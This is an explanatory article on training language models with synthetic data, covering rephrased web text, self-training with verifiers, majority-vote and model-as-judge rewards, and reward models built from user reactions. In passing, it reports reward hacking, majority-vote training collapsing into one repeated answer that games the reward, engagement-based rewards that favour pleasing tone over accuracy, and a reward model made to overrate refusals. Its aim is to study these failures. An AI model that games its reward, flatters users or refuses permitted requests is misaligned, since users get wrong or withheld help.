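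Synthetic text other than rephrased web pages did poorly in the same study, as textbooks did for Kang and colleagues. Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, scored 10.3, and Pleias' SYNTH scored 10.0. Such text is more useful in a mixture. In *BeyondWeb*, mixing Cosmopedia half and half with good web text gave 47.1 per cent accuracy, against 45.5 for repeating the web text. Plain summaries of the web pages scored 46.7, so much of Cosmopedia's benefit may come from stating information in fewer words.

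With some methods, rephrased text can speed up training even on its own. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model with 2.7 billion parameters, for which 84 billion tokens of poorly rated pages were rewritten as textbooks, children's books and blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text clearly beat one trained on low-quality pages and matched models trained on better originals. Its generator, Qwen3-8B, is newer than the one Kang and colleagues used, and the source pages had more room for improvement. In the Hugging Face experiments, training on mathematics problems alone gave a score of 15.2, almost as high as the mixture, whereas with tutorials alone the score fell to 12.3.

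The measured benefit of synthetic text also depends on the test. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on synthetic question-and-answer text scored 48.2 per cent on general question answering, against 48.4 per cent for one trained on a mixture. But it predicted many kinds of human text much worse, probably because the clean synthetic text lacked the tags, symbols and styles of real documents. Kang and colleagues measured only the loss on human text, where this weakness matters most.

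### The best share

To find a more exact ratio, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models with up to 1 billion parameters. The best share of Wikipedia-style text was consistently around 30 per cent. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 to 30 per cent as models and budgets grew, while for textbooks it started below 5 per cent and rose. The 30 per cent figure is approximate because the search included shares of 20 and 50 per cent but nothing in between, though good results at 33 per cent in the main runs support it.

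Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, also count the cost of generation. For a student with $N$ parameters, a rephraser with $N_r$ and a synthetic share of $R$, they estimate the total number of operations as

$$C = 6ND + 4N_rRD$$

The first term is the compute used for training, and the second is the compute used to read the source pages and write the new ones. At a share of 32 per cent, rephrasing adds 21 per cent to the training compute if the rephraser is the same size as the student. If the student has 22 billion parameters and the rephraser has 1.7 billion, it adds less than 2 per cent. This is one reason the best share rose with the compute budget, from under 10 per cent at $3\times10^{18}$ operations to 32 per cent at $10^{22}$.

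| Study | Web text | Test | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Loss on human text | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | High-quality FineWeb | 12 benchmarks | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu | Loss on 16 sources of text | 32% at the largest budget |
| Roberts and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu | Loss on mathematics and code answers | Up to 100% |

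The higher shares of synthetic text come from tests of particular skills. Training on pages rewritten as worked problems prepares a model well for a mathematics test, but does little to help it predict how people write on forums. Therefore, 30 per cent is a reasonable starting point for general text prediction, but a developer who cares mostly about mathematics may want much more.

The results also differ on model size. Kang and colleagues projected that larger models would tolerate less synthetic text, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a best share of about 12.5 per cent at 3 billion parameters and 25 per cent at 6 billion. The best share at 6 billion could be even higher, since 25 per cent was the most tested at that size. The two studies also differed in what synthetic text was compared with. In the 2026 experiment it partly replaced repeated web text, which becomes less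 useful with every pass, whereas Kang and colleagues could always add new pages.

### Do larger generators write better training text?

Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same pages, then trained smaller models on the results. Text from the 8-billion model was consistently better for training than text from the 3-billion model. Text from the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion model's in question-and-answer format, and worse in the style of Wikipedia articles. The smaller models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on only 5 billion tokens, at most a fifth of them synthetic, so Kang and colleagues could have missed a benefit that appears later in training.

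Other studies found that the benefit of a larger generator levels off, though at different points. *BeyondWeb* reports little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues found none beyond 1 billion for most prompts, and the result was much the same for students with up to 6.2 billion parameters. Task difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement. When the prompt required the generator to analyse a page and plan before rewriting it, a 4-billion-parameter model did better than a 1-billion-parameter one.

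Variety seems to matter more than size. Niklaus and colleagues compared SmolLM2 and Qwen3, both with 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 mathematics problems each. Every Qwen3 output had a problem and a solution, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's text nevertheless performed better. Qwen3 began 115 of its outputs with the same words, while SmolLM2 used its most common opening three times.

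### Large models and scarce text

Whether rephrasing still helps large models is in dispute. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated what a rephrased token is worth compared with a fresh one. They replaced the data term of the scaling law with

$$\frac{B}{(D+\eta D')^{\beta}}$$

where $D$ is the amount of fresh text, $D'$ the amount of rephrased text and $\eta$ the value of one rephrased token, from 0 for useless to 1 for as good as new. They found that $\eta$ falls as models grow, as fresh text becomes more plentiful and as the same pages are rephrased more often. Extending the trend, they concluded that rephrasing stops being effective at about 7 billion parameters. Their largest model had 600 million.

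Roberts and colleagues then trained a model with 22 billion parameters and found that it still benefited from rephrased text. With 32 per cent rephrased text in the training data, its loss across 16 sources was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for web text alone. The budget allowed only about 75 billion training tokens, far fewer than a commercial model of that size would get. A difference in generators can't explain why the two teams' results conflict, because both used SmolLM2 1.7B and similar formats.

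The choice of test text better explains the difference between the two results. Qin and colleagues measured the loss on unseen documents from the corpus they trained on, while Roberts and colleagues included sources very different from their training pages. Rephrasing made almost no difference to the 22-billion model on ordinary web text from C4. On code, the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the average improvement. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code that FineWeb-Edu lacks, so its rephrased text probably carried some of that information to the student. The student still outperformed SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training computation.

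A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues used almost no help from a stronger model. They limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens and trained a rephraser of the same size as the student on it, adding a stronger model's rewrites of only 1,000 documents to teach the rephraser to follow the prompts. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, a mixture that included the rephraser's text beat the best result from repeating the original pages. For the largest student, the best share of rephrased text rose from 13 per cent when the training budget equalled three passes over the pages to 71 per cent when it equalled 24. The rephraser could add little information that was not already in the pages, but each rewrite started from a human document and gave the student another way to learn its content, whereas further repetition led to overfitting.

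The benefit of adding rephrased text eventually levels off. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model rephrase 200 million tokens of web text to train a 300-million-parameter student. With 32 versions of each page, the student's loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then levelled off. Training on 1.48 times as much real text would have achieved the same loss. At an average of 708 tokens each, the versions total about 3.7 billion tokens, yet they lowered the loss only as much as 96 million more tokens of real text would have. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the equivalent amount of real text from 1.48 to 1.64 times the original. Inserting model-written explanations between parts of the original page raised it to 1.80 times, though Kim and colleagues suspect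 that more of this gain comes from the larger model's own knowledge.

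## How can a model improve by training on its own answers?

A model that trains on its own answers has no source text to draw on, unlike one that rephrases web pages, so anything it learns must come from the choice of which answers to keep. Without that choice, training changes nothing on average, and a short calculation shows why.

### Why unselected answers teach nothing

Training on a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. This direction is the gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$. If the model itself wrote the response, the average gradient over everything it might have written is

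$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

$$=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0$$

The first line uses the rule that the derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the derivative of a sum that always equals one, so the result is zero. Rarer responses are sampled less often but get larger pushes, so the pushes balance out on average.

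Any actual batch of samples still moves the parameters a little. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model's expected entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, keeps falling as these noisy updates accumulate. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, and a noisy update moves them to 60 and 40 per cent, with either answer equally likely to gain. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, each answer's probability is still 50 per cent, but in both outcomes the model is less varied and its entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.67.

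The calculation assumes that the samples follow the model's exact probabilities. Developers often sample at a low temperature, and training on those samples pushes the model towards what it already tends to write.

Selection changes the result. If each response has a reward $r$ of one when it is correct and zero when it is not, the average gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

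The right-hand side is the gradient of the model's success rate, so training on correct responses alone makes correct responses more likely. By the zero result above, adding the same constant to every reward has no effect on average, so only the differences between rewards provide useful information.

### Keeping the correct answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned this into a simple procedure for questions with known answers:

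1. Show the model ten worked examples and a new question, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Keep the response if the answer is correct.
3. For each question it got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask again. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Have the fine-tuned model answer the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

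Each round starts from the original model to limit overfitting.

The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each. With worked examples in the prompt but no training, GPT-J answered 36.6 per cent correctly. Fine-tuning it on the answers alone raised this to 60.0 per cent, and STaR raised it to 72.5, close to the 73.0 of a fine-tuned GPT-3 that was 30 times as large. The dataset contained only questions and answers, so the model wrote nearly all the reasoning it trained on. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1 to only 10.7 per cent.

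Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar method, ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They generated 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from APPS. They checked the mathematics against known answers and ran tests on the programs. Models solve easy problems far more often than hard ones, so the researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. If a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, 32 attempts at each give about 29 correct solutions to the first and three to the second. The limit reduces the 29 to ten.

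Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a small PaLM 2 model and by 6.3 for the largest. Repeating the process helped somewhat, as the largest model reached 41.9 per cent after three rounds, compared with 40.3 per cent after one round with three times as many samples. On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round and accuracy fell in the second, probably because the model overfitted to the small set of problems.

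Singh and colleagues also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution from each source for each of about 5,000 questions. The model's own solutions worked better. They suggest this is because these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway, so it has less to change to learn from them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning also uses them, by making them less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a large base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result or ran code against tests, and another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning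 between the required markers.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the $G$ responses to the same question. Response $i$ receives an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and the format reward is the same for all, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A weak KL penalty limited the change, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still move a long way.

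Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, often after writing "wait". It wrote about 5.3 million responses during training. The accuracy checks marked each one right or wrong, which is at most one bit per response, or about 670 kilobytes in total, so most of what the model needed must have been in its parameters already. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pre-training text contained many mathematical solutions and programs, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

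R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, the rejection-sampling stage used about 800,000 examples, including some that did not involve reasoning. The extra stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8, but they raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from R1-Zero's 24.7 to 87.6.

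In 2026, developers including the K2 Team and DeepSeek still build this kind of training around verifiers. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, and *KARL* (2026) uses it to train agents that search for information over many steps.

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek-V4 uses to merge its expert models, has also spread. Huang and colleagues identify one reason it works well late in training. Once the student matches the teacher, both assign the same probability to any response, so comparing their probabilities adds no noise, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses is still noisy.

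### Problems that are too hard or too easy

A verifier can reward only what the model produces. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts include a correct one is $1-(1-p)^k$. For GRPO, a group must also contain a wrong answer, because equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero. With eight attempts, the chances are:

| Success rate | At least one correct | Both correct and wrong answers |
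|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | Over 99% | 99% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 57% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 8% |

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Problems that the model almost always solves also waste computing time. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical rewards and draws new ones until the batch is full. *KARL* removes such problems before training starts. Neither method helps the model with problems it never solves.

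Practice on easier problems sometimes helps a model learn to solve harder ones. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J on addition without hints, it generally did poorly on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent after one round. But a model must already solve some problems to begin improving this way, and the older and smaller GPT-2 could not get started even on addition.

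### Right answers from bad reasoning

Most of these verifiers check only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found explanations on CommonsenseQA that asserted, without giving a reason, that the chosen answer had the property in the question. When they sampled at a higher temperature to get more correct answers, the model reached correct answers through faulty reasoning more often, and in arithmetic the written steps eventually became meaningless. Hints carry a similar risk, because a model given the answer can invent reasoning that leads to it. In early experiments, Singh and colleagues found that hints produced many more such false positives, and left hints out of ReST-EM.

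A model is less likely to succeed by luck on programming tests, or on mathematics problems whose answer could be any number. But luck matters more when the model has hundreds of attempts at each problem, which complicates the main test of what reinforcement learning adds.

### New ability or better odds?

Researchers test whether training has taught a model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that has only become more reliable will improve at pass@1 but gain little when $k$ is large, because the model before training could already find the same solutions given enough attempts.

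In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems involving images when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

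A simple case shows how both results can hold. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 5 per cent to zero. Average accuracy rises from 17.5 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues checked that the base models had not succeeded through lucky guesses. On GSM8K, they read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The base model also gave high probability to the trained models' responses. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses beat its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that learning from a stronger teacher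 can add something that training with a verifier does not.

The loss of variety has more than one cause. Huang and colleagues show that an ideal update would raise the probabilities of two equally likely correct solutions by the same amount. In practice, noise puts one ahead, and the gap can grow. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems, so low entropy is not the whole explanation. Adding an ordinary KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Huang and colleagues instead penalise only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses, which preserved more variety at the same accuracy in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

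ReST-EM did not have this problem. Pass@k rose at every value of $k$ that Singh and colleagues tested, usually most at one attempt. Their method ran for only a few rounds, restarted from the base model each time and limited the number of solutions per problem, all of which may have helped keep the model's answers varied.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some later studies support the view that training mainly makes models more reliable at what they can already do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing an answer within the token limit or from being right more often on problems that both models could solve. The trained models rarely solved problems that their predecessors had failed eight times. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that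 found backtracking and self-checking in base models, so R1-Zero's tendency to write "wait" may not have been new either.

Other results show a real expansion:

- **A controlled task.** In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. Rejection sampling improved faster at first but then levelled off.
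- **A very large model.** *Ring-Zero* reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then stopped rising, while pass@1 continued to climb. This suggests that a period of discovery came before the period of better odds.
- **Search agents.** The *KARL* agent scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the starting model would have caught up later.
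- **A different objective.** *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the logarithm of the success rate $\rho$. Its gradient is $\nabla\rho/\rho$, which gives a problem with a 1 per cent success rate 50 times the weight of one with 50 per cent. In most of the experiments, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model even at very large $k$.

Many of the reported differences are small enough to be noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training on tool use made five comparison questions newly solvable and one no longer solvable. It found no net change in mathematics, which the training had not included.

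Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured this noise by testing an unchanged model twice. Qwen3-8B failed 25 AIME problems in all 128 attempts, then solved seven of them when the researchers ran the test again. A common way of counting new abilities would have included those seven, even though the model had received no further training.

To get a firmer baseline, they pooled 1,408 attempts per problem and looked at the 22 problems the untrained model had solved at most five times. Training on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B clearly improved results on 8 to 11 of these problems, depending on the run, while three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

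The self-training in this experiment lasted only about 270 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, so it provides little evidence about long runs. Training on verified answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, but the model also lost 106 problems that it had previously solved more than half the time. Chance alone would account for about eight of these losses.

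The dispute is partly about definitions. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so whether the base model "could already" solve a problem depends on the number of attempts allowed. If training makes a solution appear in half of attempts instead of one in a million, the user has a new ability, even though the verifier only selected that solution. Short runs on ordinary mathematics problems mostly make existing solutions more reliable. The controlled task shows that longer training can do more, apparently because solving easier problems helps the model solve harder ones.

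### When the model is the judge

Most requests to a language model have no reference answer to check a response against, but a model can judge the responses instead. Anthropic introduced a well-known version of this approach, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model writes a response, criticises it according to a short list of written principles, revises it, and trains on the revision. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of responses against the same principles, and its choices train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People write the principles, which takes far less work than making thousands of individual judgements.

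In the self-rewarding method that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model writes several responses to a prompt, grades them and trains to prefer the ones it graded higher. The updated model then writes and grades the responses in the next round, so the grading can improve too.

To make R1 more helpful in general, DeepSeek trained a reward model on DeepSeek-V3's judgements. V3 compared two responses to the same question four times, in random order because models tend to favour a particular position. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses, which left 66,000 pairs. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

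Self-judging can work only if the model is better at recognising a good response than at writing one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the responses are correct, and that the judge accepts correct ones with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of correct responses among those accepted is

$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

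If 20 per cent of a model's answers are correct ($p=0.2$), and a judge keeps 80 per cent of the correct answers ($a=0.8$) and 20 per cent of the wrong ones ($b=0.2$), selection raises the share of correct answers from 20 to 50 per cent. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the share stays at 20 per cent, and training on the selected answers is no better than training on unselected ones. If the judge keeps wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, training makes the model worse.

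Checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one for some tasks, such as factorisation, where multiplying two numbers takes much less work than finding them. It is less clear that judging a historical claim is easier than making it, because a model with a false fact in its parameters may both write the claim and accept it. A judge's mistakes also matter more as training goes on. The model learns to write answers that the judge accepts, so any type of wrong answer that the judge tends to accept becomes more common. Rewards based on users' reactions have a similar weakness.

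### Majority vote as a reward

A model can also learn from agreement among its own answers. It answers a question many times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Choosing the most common answer is often more accurate than relying on a single one. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek did this. Training on the most common answers can then make the model's single responses more accurate too.

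Training a model on its most common answer to a question helps only if that answer is right. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to one question 40 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 30 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, the most common answer will be the right one, and training pushes its probability towards 100 per cent. On a second question, the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 40 per cent, so training pushes the probability of the right answer towards zero. Average accuracy across the two questions still rises, from 35 to about 50 per cent, but the model permanently loses the ability to answer the second. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, the most likely answer approaches a probability of one, whether or not it is correct.

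Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how far such training could go. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 17,398 mostly competition-level problems from DAPO, and 919 from past AIME exams. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward of one for each solution whose answer matched the majority answer. They then measured the model's accuracy on separate competition problems.

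At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. At its best, the model was roughly twice as accurate as before on all three training sets. With MATH and the AIME papers, it essentially matched the peak performance of a model trained on correct answers. With DAPO, it reached 75 per cent of that model's final performance. These early gains may be partly due to the choice of model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that in earlier studies of such training, models improved even with spurious rewards, or because they had already been exposed to the test problems.

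On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The responses had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree with each other. Training on MATH for more than two passes ended the same way.

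The collapse did not occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer per problem, and once all its attempts agreed, training had nothing more to change. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) suggests that the number of problems matters because they share parameters. A small push towards one answer on some problems spreads to others, and with enough problems the push grows faster than it fades. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small model, the collapse disappeared, and it returned when he restored that direction.

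A small training set does not protect a model if its first majority votes are wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose majority answers on AIME 2025 were nearly all incorrect. During training, its answers agreed more and more, and its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing more responses per problem made training steadier, but when the majority answer is wrong, a larger sample only identifies that wrong answer more reliably.

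Other self-made rewards fail too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority votes and the model's own confidence as rewards over long training runs on several models and subjects. Only voting on mathematics problems with a model specialised in mathematics remained stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after performance in mathematics collapsed, models trained on votes did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, while models trained on confidence got worse at those too.

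The vote may not show that training is going wrong. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the majority answers rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent between two updates, and the votes became more unanimous. Over the same period, the share of test responses that reached the token limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that they could tell when to stop training by using a small set of problems with known answers, 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset. They also tried taking the original model's majority answer to each problem and keeping it fixed throughout training. This made training much more stable and worked about as well as updating the majority answers, which suggests that most of the benefit was already in the original model's answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, and the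 researchers could identify these without an answer key by choosing problems where a large majority of the model's answers agreed.

Later methods try to catch wrong answers that win the majority vote. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) summarises several, including Co-rewarding, which compares answers across different wordings of a question. Another method, Self-Harmony, scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies on the original question and a reworded one. An answer with 80 per cent of the votes on one wording and 10 per cent on the other scores 18 per cent, so it loses to an answer with 40 per cent on both. This removes answers that depend on how the question is worded, but not mistakes that the model makes with every wording.

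Outside information is the surest remedy for those mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes obtaining true answers for selected problems. In a test that used the answer key to find the wrong votes, reducing their influence on training substantially reduced the collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. These checks matter most on hard problems, because the majority answer is wrong much more often there and the model has the most to learn from them.

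## How do user ratings become a training signal?

Users can judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether a birthday message is touching or an explanation suits the person who asked for it. They sometimes show their judgment by pressing a button or writing back. These reactions provide information from outside the model, but they are rare, and people have many reasons for them besides quality. One way to use them is to train a second model to predict how users will react, then train the language model to write responses that get better predicted reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest published account of this method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used it at Meta with heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot.

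Recommendation systems had long learned from clicks and likes, and researchers had tried similar methods on chatbots. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated from people's replies whether they were satisfied. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues had crowdworkers mark every chatbot reply as good or bad and explain what was wrong with the bad ones. They trained a small model to predict the label and used it to choose among candidate replies. Feedback on a specific fault, such as a poor search query, helped more than the label did. Ordinary users, unlike these crowdworkers, almost never rate replies.

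### Why hearts?

Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a response and pick a heart. About 0.1 per cent of responses receive one. Most hearts come from conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use one to end a conversation.

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They tested the link to satisfaction by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for factors such as how many prompts they sent that first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day rate of heart reactions was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying active. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7 per cent lower odds.

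This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts. The largest increase Meta later achieved was 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 per cent even if the link were entirely causal.

### Training the predictor

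The training set contains 1 million examples. Each has up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label $y$, which is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. Han and colleagues took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single probability $p$. They trained this predicted-rating model, which they call P[Love], with the binary cross-entropy loss:

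$$L=-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

When there is a heart, only the first term counts, so a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. When there is no heart, only the second term counts and the two losses swap. If a fraction $q$ of similar responses have hearts, their average loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p=q$, so the best prediction is the frequency of hearts among similar responses.

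The method can work even though a missing heart does not mean that the user disliked the response. Nearly every response gets a label of 0, including most of the excellent ones, so a single label is almost no evidence of how good a response is. But if users give hearts to 3 in 1,000 warm farewells and 1 in 1,000 responses overall, the model learns to score warm farewells higher, even though 997 in 1,000 of them got no heart.

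If users seldom send hearts for computer code, P[Love] will score a perfect program lower than a mediocre message of encouragement. P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely react well to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

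Another option is to leave out the users who expressed no opinion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-OSS-120B classify what users wrote after a response. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82 per cent expressed no clear opinion, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. Peng and colleagues counted engaged follow-up questions as mildly positive, dropped the remaining neutral cases, and kept 186,000 responses with ratings $y$ from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction). Their reward model estimates the chance that the rating exceeds each level and adds the chances up:

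$$R=1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3)$$

With chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the expected rating. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7 per cent on a hard test of whether reward models prefer correct answers to merely polished ones. The best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 62.8 per cent, though several conventional models did better on other tests.

Unfair complaints about refusals also had a surprisingly large effect. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which a user had objected to a justified refusal, and corrected the labels. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which a reward model with 4 billion parameters preferred the proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. But they also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent, so they probably made it overrate refusals.

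### What does a score of 50 per cent mean?

A random sample of 1 million responses would contain only about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10 per cent, which changes the meaning of the scores. In real traffic there are 999 responses without a heart for every one with a heart, while in the training set there are nine. The odds of a heart are thus 111 times as high in the training set, assuming that Meta sampled each group at random. To convert a score $p$ back to a real probability, one divides the odds by 111:

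$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}}=\frac{1}{111}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, which correspond to odds of 1 to 111 in real traffic, or a chance of about 0.9 per cent. A score of 10 per cent corresponds to the average chance of 0.1 per cent, and a score of 90 per cent to a chance of 7.5 per cent.

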